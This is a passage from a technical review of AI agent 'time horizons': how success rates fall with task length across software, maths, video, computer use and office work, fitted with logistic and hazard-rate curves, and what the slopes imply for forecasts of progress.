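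Among the other three domains, success collapsed on web tasks after very little lengthening but held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks. This difference may come from how the tasks were chosen and lengthened rather than from the domains themselves. Wang and colleagues lengthened web tasks by joining separate tasks together, but lengthened operating-system tasks by inserting extra steps, such as permission checks, into a single task. An extra permission check is probably easier than another whole task. They also started with web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, so the success rate would have dropped a little on the next run even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

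In some tasks, a late step can depend on a much earlier one. One agent set a shop's filter to new products only, browsed for a long time, and then put a refurbished item in the basket, even though the instruction was still in its context. An agent has no time to forget such a condition in a short task, so these failures are rare in short tasks and make success fall more steeply as tasks get longer.

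These experiments show that length by itself lowers success, by an amount that depends on the task's structure. They don't give a slope per doubling of human time, because nobody timed people on the lengthened tasks.

### Guiding a person through a task

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulation where the model sees through a person's smart glasses and gives spoken advice. Its 120 tasks fall into six families, such as finding a lost object or guiding a laboratory clean-up. Task length was the number of actions in a reference solution, which doesn't increase when a model struggles. The study fitted a separate logistic curve for each of eight models in each family, and success falls with length in 45 of the 48 curves.

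Success dropped by an average of 43 percentage points (95% interval 29 to 58) from the shortest to the longest tasks in a family. The researchers call this result provisional, and it compares different tasks rather than versions of one task at different lengths. Because they rescaled length to run from 0 to 1 within each family, the slopes can't be converted to a drop per doubling of length or compared between families.

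The same study contains a more direct test of dependent steps. The researchers froze each task just before a decision and asked the model a single question about it, such as what the person should do next. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.1, with 20 tasks per family:

| Family | Single question | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 65% | 25% |
| Accessibility | 65% | 30% |
| Guidance | 45% | 20% |
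| Prevention | 75% | 50% |
| Finding | 50% | 40% |
| Decision | 70% | 85% |

Success drops by more than half in the three families that require a long series of instructions, but not at all in the Decision family, where a task often depends on a single judgement. The two columns use different scoring, so the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern is what compounding would produce. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason. Letting models keep written notes improved success on Prevention and Finding tasks but not consistently on Guidance, and on Planning success stayed level or dropped slightly.

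### Equally long tasks that aren't equally hard

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks that each take people two hours. It succeeds 95% of the time on the first, 50% on the second and 5% on the third, so its average success rate is 50%. If all three tasks become twice as long and the log-odds of success on each fall by 1.0, the success rates become 87%, 27% and 2%, and the average becomes 39%. The log-odds of the average fall by only 0.46.

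The pooled curve is flatter because the easy task still has a high success rate after the change and the hard one had little left to lose. Only the middle task responds much to length. If difficulty follows a bell curve, a standard approximation gives the size of the effect:

pooled slope ≈ slope among equally hard tasks ÷ √(1 + 0.35 × SD²)

If difficulty among tasks of equal length has a standard deviation (SD) of 1 in log-odds, a slope of 1.0 becomes 0.86. With an SD of 3, it becomes 0.49.

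Mittal's projections for other benchmarks seem to show this effect. The average reliability per step in that study was 0.61, which would give a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but Mittal projects 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. Those figures make sense only as averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, where the reliable pairings of model and task keep the average up after the others have failed. Fogelson and colleagues mention a similar effect when a model makes repeated attempts at a benchmark. If all the questions were equally hard, the failure rate would fall exponentially with the number of attempts, but a mixture of easy and hard questions makes it fall more slowly.

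METR's GPT-5 results allow a rough estimate of how much task difficulty varies in its suite. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If difficulty follows a bell curve and GPT-5 attempted each task about six times, those proportions imply a standard deviation of about 5 log-odds.

With that much spread, a pooled slope of 0.58 implies a slope of about 1.8 among equally hard tasks. That is twice the slope that compounding at a constant rate would give, and again suggests that longer tasks have harder steps as well as more of them. The estimate is rough, since six successes out of six are consistent with both a 95% and a 99.9% chance of success. But if the spread is close to this size, METR's slope reflects the variety of its tasks as much as the effect of length.

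A benchmark whose tasks are all of one kind should therefore have a steeper slope than a mixed suite, even if length affects the agent equally in both. This could explain part of the difference in slope between METR's suite and Project Euler or LiveCodeBench. Nobody has estimated the spread on those two benchmarks, so the explanation is untested.

Variation in task difficulty explains little of the shallow slope for office work. Each worker in the study rated five models' answers to one scenario, so if scenarios varied greatly in difficulty, the five ratings would tend to agree. The standard errors that Mertens and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between ratings of the same scenario. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 log-odds between scenarios, part of which must come from some workers being stricter than others. Even the full 1.1 would flatten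 the slope by only about a sixth, from 0.10 to 0.08.

### Errors in human time

Timing errors flatten the curve in the same way, because a long task recorded as short looks like an unusually hard short task. The spread they add to apparent difficulty equals the timing error, measured in doublings of task length, multiplied by the slope among tasks that are equally hard for their length.

METR estimates that timing errors have a standard deviation of about 1.2 doublings for a single timed attempt and 1.6 for a researcher's guess. At a slope of 1.8, these errors would produce a spread of 2.2 to 2.8 log-odds. Because variances add and standard deviations do not, timing errors would account for between a fifth and a third of the variance on METR's suite, and real differences in difficulty would account for the rest. Perfect timing would then raise the pooled slope from 0.58 to between 0.64 and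 0.68.

Timing errors matter more in the office study, but errors of a believable size don't bring its slope up to 0.6.

### Candidate explanations by domain

| Domain | Slope | What could explain it | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite | 0.6 | A steep effect of length, flattened by very mixed tasks | Repeated runs, simulated timing errors |
| LiveCodeBench | About 1.4 | Similar tasks, harder steps, or a poor time scale | None of these |
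| Project Euler | About 1.3 | Similar tasks and harder steps | Different sets of human times, growth in token use |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 0.6 | Many checkpoints that all have to pass | Step limits |
| Most video questions | Under 0.2 | Few extra steps in longer videos | Amount of relevant footage, for one small model |
| Office work | 0.08 | Short answers to long jobs, plus timing errors | Stricter standards, rater attention, simulated timing errors |

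The explanation for video is the best supported, because METR directly tested the amount of relevant footage and the only steep slope comes from Moment-Video, where the model has to search the entire clip. For office work, the short answers are the most likely cause, but a proper test would require models to produce the full week's work, with tools and files, and the same workers to rate it.

The software and maths slopes are harder to interpret because some causes steepen them and others flatten them. Variation in difficulty and timing errors flatten METR's curve, while the change in subject matter as tasks get longer may steepen it. All-or-nothing scoring steepens the curve for computer use, and faulty questions flatten the curve for any model that has nearly solved a benchmark. An experiment could separate these causes by lengthening software tasks in stages, timing people at every stage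 and running each agent many times on each version. The slope within each task would show the effect of length, and the differences between tasks would show how much difficulty varies.

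## Whether one curve shape fits every domain

METR fits a logistic curve in every domain and borrows a slope of 0.6 where it can't measure one. Whether this is justified depends on three separate claims:

- Success follows the same family of curve in every domain, such as the logistic, even if the horizon and slope differ.
- The slope is the same in every domain.
- Within a domain, all agents have the same slope.

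A slope measured on software tasks applies to another domain only if both domains have the same slope. If only the agents within a domain share a slope, researchers need to estimate it separately for each domain, but they can pool results from many agents when each agent's results are too noisy to give a reliable estimate.

### Slopes differ between domains

A single agent's slope changes between domains. GPT-5's slope is about 0.58 on METR's suite and 1.1 on Project Euler, so differences between the agents studied don't fully explain the range of measured slopes.

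*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested the same ten open models in three domains, using the same length bands in each. There were 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of domain and length band. Results for each domain are average partial credit. The last column below assumes typical task lengths of 3 minutes in the shortest band and 3 hours in the longest.

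| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Fall in log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

These figures differ more than tenfold. They measure partial credit, which falls more gently than full success, so they can be compared with each other but not with slopes for full success. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25.

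Some of the difference may come from the measurements. The human times are estimates that the researchers checked against their own times on a sample of tasks. Grading also varied, since software had to pass tests while web answers only had to match loosely. But neither problem seems likely to explain why success barely falls with task length in document processing and falls steeply in software, so a single slope for all domains looks wrong.

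### A constant chance of failure per minute

The simplest candidate for a universal curve has no adjustable slope at all. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it for METR's original results in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It is the constant-hazard model that METR assumed for Tesla's software. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time, given no failure so far. If the hazard never changes, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* has this chance on a task of length *t*:

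probability of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

As in a chain of steps that all have to succeed, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which 2^(−*t*/*h*) equals 0.8, where *h* is the 50% horizon. Solving gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32, so on this curve the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon.

To get the slope, write the log-odds as −ln(2^(*t*/*h*) − 1) and differentiate with respect to the number of doublings in *t*. With *p* as the probability of success, the result is:

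slope = 0.693 × (−ln *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

The slope in log-odds is 0.77 at 80% success, 0.96 at 50% (0.693 × 0.693 ÷ 0.5) and 1.39 at 20%. The curve therefore steepens as success falls, whereas a logistic curve has the same slope throughout. This makes the ratio of the two horizons a fairer basis for comparison than the midpoint slope alone.

| Kind of work | Slope | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
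| Constant-hazard model | 0.96 at the midpoint | 0.32 |
| METR suite | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Project Euler, median model | 1.3 | 0.49 |
| LiveCodeBench | About 1.4 | 0.50 |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Office work | 0.08 | Under 0.00001 |

Ord based his case for an exponential curve on METR's suite, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error of the 0.32 that an exponential curve predicts. He also drew exponential curves over the results of six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. He did not formally test the fit, and he left open whether the model applies to other suites of tasks.

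A constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, doesn't fit most domains. Computer use is a clear example, although its slope of about 0.6 is not far from the 0.96 that a constant hazard implies. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take people under 45 minutes. If those typically take 30 minutes, a constant hazard would give it 4% success on workflows of 45 to 90 minutes and 0.5% on those of 90 to 137 minutes. It actually completed 19% and 17%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only about 20 workflows in each band.

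The best support for the exponential curve outside METR's suite comes from Project Euler problems, which Holmes and Schmitt sorted into six groups by human time. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate, and it accounted for 92% of the variation between groups for the median model and 99% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, as Ord's model predicts.

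However, the fit makes the exponential model look better than it should, because Holmes and Schmitt dropped any group in which an agent solved nothing, as zero has no logarithm. Those groups are the most likely to show success falling faster than an exponential. In their separate logistic fits, the 80% horizon is more than 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the ratio an exponential implies, for the other 16 models that worked without an elaborate solving loop. When they let the exponential line start anywhere instead of at 100%, it started at an impossible 159% for Kimi K2 Thinking, which suggests that this model's success stays high at first and then drops quickly. They also doubt that the theory suits Project Euler, since a problem there often depends on one mathematical insight, after which little can go wrong.

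Whether the failure rate looks constant also depends on whether task length is measured in steps or in human time. Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. They assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps as the shortest tasks. With a constant failure rate per step, Qwen3 30B's success rate would have dropped from 76% on the shortest tasks to 33% on the long ones, but it dropped to 22%. However, the long tasks take people about 20 times as long as the shortest ones. A constant failure rate per human minute would have reduced success to 0.4%, so by that measure success fell much less than predicted.

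### A falling hazard

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve. This is a standard model of survival times with one extra number, the shape *k*:

probability of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when the shape is 1, falls as the task goes on when the shape is below 1, and rises when it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of the shape were below 1 for every agent and mostly around 0.6, and they changed little as agents improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

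The slope of a Weibull curve at its midpoint is 0.96 × *k*, where *k* is the shape, so a shape of 0.6 gives a slope of 0.58 and a shape of 0.37 gives 0.36. METR's logistic curves have almost the same slopes, 0.6 for agents and 0.38 for people, so Hamilton's falling hazard and METR's shallow slope are the same finding in different units. Matching the median horizon ratio on Project Euler would require a shape of about 1.5, which means a rising hazard, so neither a falling nor a constant hazard fits every domain.

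Ord reports that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull. Near the 50% horizon it hardly matters which one a researcher uses, but far from it they diverge, as these calculated examples show:

| Curve | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | 99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | Success at ⅛ of the 50% horizon | Success at 8 times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 0.014 | 92% | 0.4% |
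| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.0009 | 82% | 9% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 86% | 14% |

The 99% horizons differed even more in Hamilton's fits, where the Weibull horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

Most other domains have far less data than METR's suite. LiveCodeBench has three difficulty bands and OSWorld 2.0 has five length bands, so almost any smooth falling curve would fit them. The claim that all domains share a family of curves is therefore mostly untested. A shared family would also need to level off above zero where agents can guess and below 100% where some tasks are faulty, and plain logistic and Weibull curves do neither.

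### The same curve from different causes

A success curve can't establish that a falling hazard reflects something about the agents, such as making fewer mistakes as they settle into a task, because the curve combines tasks of different difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent then succeeds on 74% of 10-minute tasks, 43% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 74% at 10 minutes would give 16% at one hour and under 0.1% at four hours. The pooled hazard seems to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

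In Forethought's essay, Ord noted that mixing people of different ability could explain why people succeeded on more than 20% of the longest tasks, where a constant hazard predicted about 6%. Zhao (2026) developed this idea in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proving that any logistic success curve with a slope of 0.69 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with the rate differing between tasks. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises. Zhao's model requires the mix of easy and hard tasks to be the same at every length.

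A slope above 0.69 is more informative, because no mixture of constant hazards can produce it. The slope exceeds 0.69 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. This is true of all 17 models on Project Euler, so the risk of failure there accumulates faster than in proportion to human time. METR's average slope of 0.6 is below the limit, so its curve is consistent with a constant hazard, a rising one or a slightly falling one. The very shallow curves for office work and video are almost no evidence of how the hazard changes within a task.

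Repeated runs give some evidence about the curve's shape. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. With a constant hazard, doubling the task's length also squares the chance of success, so the curve for succeeding twice should match the single-run curve shifted one doubling toward shorter tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the shift is smaller.

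Zhao measured this shift in METR's data. For the five leading agents on the original suite, it was between 0.24 and 0.45 doublings, and all five 95% intervals were below 1, even with pairs of runs from different batches. That points to a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's reading. On the enlarged suite, the intervals were below 1 for only three of five agents, and when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, they were below 1 for none of ten.

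A small shift could also mean that human time only roughly tracks how hard a task is for an agent. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments on the same task at several lengths, such as Mittal's lengthened ledgers and ciphers. Until then, two domains may have the same success curve for different reasons, and a difference in slope doesn't show that agents differ in how their performance declines during a task or how well they recover from mistakes.

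### Letting the curve bend

The curves above all assume a simple relationship between human time and success. Nguyen and Fithian estimated its shape from the data, using results on the 228 tasks of METR's enlarged suite for 26 agents, the latest from May 2026. They replaced the straight line in log-odds with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend anywhere as long as difficulty never fell as human time rose. Their model assumed that all agents shared the same curve and differed only in ability.

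They also fitted a fuller model, in which a task's difficulty is the value the curve predicts from human time, plus an adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself. The model also allows for the tendency of an agent's runs on a task to succeed or fail together.

Both versions gave nearly the same line, which was almost straight except for the flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. So an agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

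Flexible curves always fit existing data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks that weren't used to fit them. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of them aimed at the 50% and 80% horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both of their models predicted better than the straight line in all 12 combinations of scoring and weighting.

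The gain is concentrated in six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For these agents, the straight line cuts through the flat stretch, and the bent curve moves some of their horizons outside METR's original error bars. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, so METR's recent horizons don't depend much on the bend.

The straight line may still measure something useful. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of each agent's ability and found that these matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR's chart may in effect show general ability on the suite, expressed in minutes.

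Nobody has fitted a shared flexible curve to several domains, so it is unclear whether the flat stretch comes from software work, from METR's choice of tasks or from human time as a measure of task length in general. The software scores in Khanal and colleagues' study also have a flat stretch, but in a different place. They fall sharply from the shortest band to the 5-to-30-minute band, then barely change for tasks of up to two hours. If the curve's shape differs between task sets, each set's average slope depends partly on which task lengths the set covers.

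LiveCodeBench problems take about 4 to 80 minutes, and over much of that range, success on METR's suite barely changes with task length. The gap between the two slopes would therefore be larger over the same task lengths than the overall figures suggest (1.4 for LiveCodeBench and 0.6 for METR's suite).

### Do agents within a domain share a slope?

The claim that agents share a slope within a domain is best supported on METR's suite, where a single shared slope gives the best predictions for held-out task families, by both squared error and likelihood. METR first pulled each agent's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until every agent had the same slope.

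The Weibull curve, the standard logistic and one of the flexible fits did about equally well, though slightly worse than the shared slope. After METR corrected for errors in human time, the 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were also similar: 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull curve, 7 hours 38 minutes with the standard logistic and 7 hours 51 minutes with the shared slope.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 scores of their own, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of them. Their flexible curves also rely on the shared slope. METR's earlier flexible fits used a separate curve for each agent and did no better than the straight line.

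Better predictions show that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more noise than information, but they don't prove that the slopes are identical. Zhao's fits, converted to slopes, show how large that noise is. GPT-5's estimate is 0.77 on the original suite and 0.55 on the enlarged one, a change almost as large as the range across ten leading agents on the enlarged suite (0.42 to 0.70). Of those ten, the three with the longest horizons do have the shallowest slopes, as one would expect when a suite has few tasks hard enough for them to fail.

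The evidence from other domains is mixed. METR found steady slopes on LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME but not on GPQA Diamond or Video-MME, where the best agents' curves flattened. Across Khanal and colleagues' three domains combined, the ten models' slopes for full success average 0.24 and range from 0.14 to 0.44. These slopes differ somewhat more than chance would produce, mainly because Mistral Nemo, one of the weakest models, fell from 54% on the shortest tasks to 12% on the next band. Holmes and Schmitt fitted a separate slope for each model on Project Euler and didn't test a shared one. A shared slope is a sensible starting point unless an agent fails or solves nearly everything in a domain, in which case it fits poorly.

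### Is human time a usable scale?

Nguyen and Fithian also propose two tests of whether horizons measure what people want them to measure. They can be applied to any domain.

*Predictiveness* is how well human time predicts how hard tasks are for agents. It is assessed by plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time and comparing the rise of the curve with the scatter around it. A reference line shows how steep the curve must be for human time to explain half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite meets this standard overall, but its curve is too flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The video benchmarks and office work that METR and Mertens and colleagues studied have low predictiveness at all task lengths.

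*Comparability* means that equal steps on the scale mean the same thing everywhere. METR's suite lacks it in the flat stretch, where one doubling adds much less difficulty than a doubling elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian show this by plotting each agent's chance of success at fixed lengths, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, so an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at every length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

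A domain can pass one test and fail the other. Human time might predict difficulty well on average even if the curve has flat and steep stretches. A very shallow but perfectly straight curve would make every doubling equivalent, but human time would be useless for predicting success on a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian applied the comparability test only within METR's suite. Comparability clearly fails between domains, because doubling human time lowers an agent's success far more on Project Euler than in office work.

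Even if a horizon passes both tests, it is meaningful only if METR's tasks represent real work, a single number can describe an agent's ability, and human time is well measured. Nguyen and Fithian assume all three. They also warn that the nearly straight relationship may not continue beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and that a scale other than human time may work better for robots.

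### What a fair test would need

Comparing curve shapes across domains requires the result of every attempt on every task, because grouping tasks into broad length bands hides bends in the curve. It also requires measured human times from people of similar skill. The domains need to have overlapping ranges of task length, and the same agents should attempt the tasks in each domain under similar limits on steps and tokens. Several runs per task would help separate differences between tasks from chance.

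The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. If each domain's tasks were spread evenly from 1/16 to 16 times an agent's horizon, a rough calculation suggests that about 110 tasks per domain would usually be enough to distinguish a slope of 0.6 from one of 1.3. Distinguishing 0.6 from 0.8 would take around 700. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, and Project Euler's results cover 50 problems.

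Project Euler and METR's suite come closest to meeting the requirements. Both have repeated attempts on individual tasks, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have attempted both. Researchers could fit one flexible curve to the combined results and check whether a separate curve for each set predicts unseen tasks better. The main obstacle is that the human times come from different kinds of people, the five fastest solvers on Project Euler and mostly hired professionals on METR's suite. Timing METR's professionals on a sample of Project Euler problems would put both sets on the same scale.

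## What slopes and horizons say about progress

Slopes also affect how fast progress appears to be. Suppose a new model's log-odds of success are higher than its predecessor's by the same amount, *g*, at every task length. Its success curve then crosses 50% at a longer task. Adding *g* to the logistic formula and solving for the length where the log-odds are zero gives:

new 50% horizon = old 50% horizon × 2^(*g* ÷ slope)

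A gain of 0.5 in log-odds raises a 50% chance of success to 62%. Its effect on the horizon depends on the slope:

| Kind of work | Slope | Growth in horizon from a gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Euler, median model | 1.3 | 1.3 times |
| METR suite | 0.6 | 1.8 times |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro (by video length) | 0.14 | 12 times |
| Office work | 0.08 | 71 times |

The horizon's doubling time is the slope divided by the log-odds gained per month. If models gain log-odds equally fast in two domains, the horizon doubles in half the time in the domain with half the slope.

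### Fast and slow progress in the same data

Mertens and colleagues report that leading models' success on office tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to just over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. A rise from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds. At a slope of 0.081 per doubling of task length, that is equivalent to 5.4 doublings of the horizon in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months. Their own estimate is 2.7 months, from a fit to the leading models only, in which the log-odds rise by 0.41 a year and the slope is 0.093.

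Over the same period, the failure rate fell slowly, at a pace that would halve it in 2.2 to 2.8 years. A checker would have rejected about 40 of every 100 of these answers at the start and 29 at the end.

Where progress looks fastest depends on which of the two measures is used. For answers better than an average worker's, the horizon doubles every 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues describe progress as faster at the stricter standards, which is true only of the doubling times. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, because a small improvement on an almost flat curve greatly lengthens the horizon.

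Inconsistent ratings would shrink the slope and the yearly gain by roughly the same proportion, so the estimated doubling time would still be about right. But errors in the reported task lengths shrink only the slope, which makes the estimated doubling time too short. If the true slope is between 0.1 and 0.2, the horizon doubles every 3 to 6 months.

### Why a flat curve has no useful horizon

The curve for all 41 models in the office study is:

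log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

The curve predicts 60% success at the median task length of 165 minutes, which matches the observed average. Predicted success falls to 80% at under 3 seconds and to 50% at about 100 hours. Both horizons follow correctly from the curve, but neither helps someone decide whether to give a model a three-hour task.

Small changes in success also change the horizon a lot. The table compares three quality standards and two batches of ratings. Workers saw the models' answers in a fixed order in one batch and in random order in the other.

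| Ratings | Success on a 165-minute task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 60% | 100 hours |
| Average worker's quality or better | 50% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 0.2 seconds |
| Minimally sufficient, fixed order | 59% | 30 hours |
| Minimally sufficient, random order | 61% | 165 hours |

The two batches differ by one or two percentage points on a typical task and more than fivefold in horizon.

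When two curves aren't parallel, the ratio between their horizons also depends on the success threshold. Models with over 100 billion parameters have a 50% horizon about five times as long as smaller models', but an 80% horizon about 300 times as long.

Extrapolation makes the problem worse. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 leading models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks, depending on task length. One can argue about that forecast, but the same fit also implies a 50% horizon of more than 100,000 years at the start of 2030, which describes tasks that nobody has ever done.

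### Doubling times across domains

METR limits this kind of extrapolation by measuring growth only while the trend in the best models' horizons falls within the range of task lengths in a benchmark. Its cross-domain estimates date from July 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. After METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues also report a doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update.

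| Date | Work | 50% horizon of leading models | Doubling time | Slope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR suite, trend since 2019 | About 1 hour | 7 months | Measured, 0.6 | METR |
| July 2025 | METR suite, trend since 2024 | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | Measured, 0.6 | METR |
| July 2025 | Software, contest maths and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months | Measured, except on MATH | METR |
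| July 2025 | Computer use and web browsing | Roughly 2 minutes | Similar to software and maths | Assumed, 0.6 | METR |
| July 2025 | Tesla's driving software | — | About 20 months | None fitted | METR |
| January 2026 | METR suite, enlarged | — | About 3.6 months | Measured | *METR Time Horizons* |
| July 2026 | Office work, models up to August 2025 | About 1,450 hours, extrapolated | 2.7 months | Measured, 0.09 | Mertens and colleagues |
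| November 2026 | METR's newer tasks | About a week, on checkable work | 3.6 months | Measured, mostly with estimated human times | Kinniment and colleagues |

Office work has one of the shortest doubling times in the table, but a small yearly gain in log-odds of success, which is doublings per year multiplied by the slope. At a slope of 0.6, the gain is 1.0 for METR's seven-month trend and 1.8 for its four-month trend. For office work, it is 0.41. In 2024 and 2025, models' log-odds of success therefore rose less than a quarter as fast in office work as on METR's suite, although the office horizon grew faster.

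The computer-use row depends entirely on the assumed slope. If the real slope in 2025 was 0.3, the horizon was doubling about twice as fast as METR estimated, and if it was 1.2, about half as fast. METR's claim that computer use was improving at a similar rate to software is therefore less well supported than its claim that the scores were rising.

METR also suspects that its selection of benchmarks favours areas where progress is fast. People may build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, and tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Epoch AI raises a similar concern about its finding that progress recently sped up on three measures. These mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers, and progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

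### Errors in human time and the growth rate

METR's standard analysis treats the time humans take on each task as known exactly. In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data with uncertainty in those times included. The error bars on the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor affects old and new models alike and cancels out. An error that changes with task length doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If the recorded time rises only 1.8-fold whenever the true length doubles, a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would be about 3 months in true task length.

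Stretching the time axis would not affect the yearly gain in log-odds, because it changes the slope and the doubling time by the same factor. When two domains measure human time differently, it is therefore safer to compare their log-odds gains than their doubling times.

Random errors can distort measured growth too, if they affect new models more than old ones. METR estimates that correcting for them might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the correction applied only to the newest model, a doubling time of 3.6 months, measured over two years, would rise to 3.9 months, or to 4.5 months with the 60% correction. Both increases are modest compared with the gap between METR's seven-month and four-month trends.

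### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues use two images for how AI progress might look to workers. In a "crashing wave", the success curve is steep, so AI nearly always succeeds on tasks below some length and nearly always fails on longer ones. As models improve, that threshold rises, and tasks just above it quickly go from impossible to routine. In a "rising tide", the curve is nearly flat, and each new model does somewhat better on tasks of all lengths.

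They read METR's results as closer to a crashing wave and their own as a rising tide. METR's curve is steeper, but it still falls gradually. At a slope of 0.6, success falls from 90% to 10% over a 160-fold range of task lengths. An agent that succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks would still succeed on 10% of 40-hour tasks.

How sudden the change feels to a worker also depends on how fast agents improve. Going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length takes a gain of 4.4 in log-odds. At METR's current doubling time and a slope of 0.6, this would take about 2.2 years. It would take more than four years at the seven-month doubling time and almost eleven at the office study's rate. So the transition is gradual in both METR's suite and office work, and the main difference is how long it lasts.

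Success on a single task could still rise abruptly. Among equally hard tasks on METR's suite, the slope may be as high as 1.8. At that slope and a 3.6-month doubling time, success on one task would rise from 10% to 90% in about nine months. A programmer who repeats the same few tasks might see sudden improvement, while a manager who oversees hundreds of different tasks would see a steady rise.

Mertens and colleagues argue that a rising tide of gradual progress gives workers and governments several years to prepare, but that moving to longer text-based tasks offers workers little protection because AI is improving at those too. They regard their 2030 projection as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow. However, their study of short written answers doesn't rule out a crashing wave in office jobs that require a week of work with files, tools and other people.

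### Horizons as a basis for forecasts

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it argued that task length was a natural way to track agents because they struggled more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR also wanted to express progress in units people understand. Test scores were rising quickly, but models still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote assistant, and the scores gave little idea of how far they were from doing so.

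Forecasters can extrapolate from a steady doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written while she worked at METR, Cotra (2026) describes doing this in January 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too low.

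The trend was a useful starting point, but it predicted progress that was too slow. The new measurement was also very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate.

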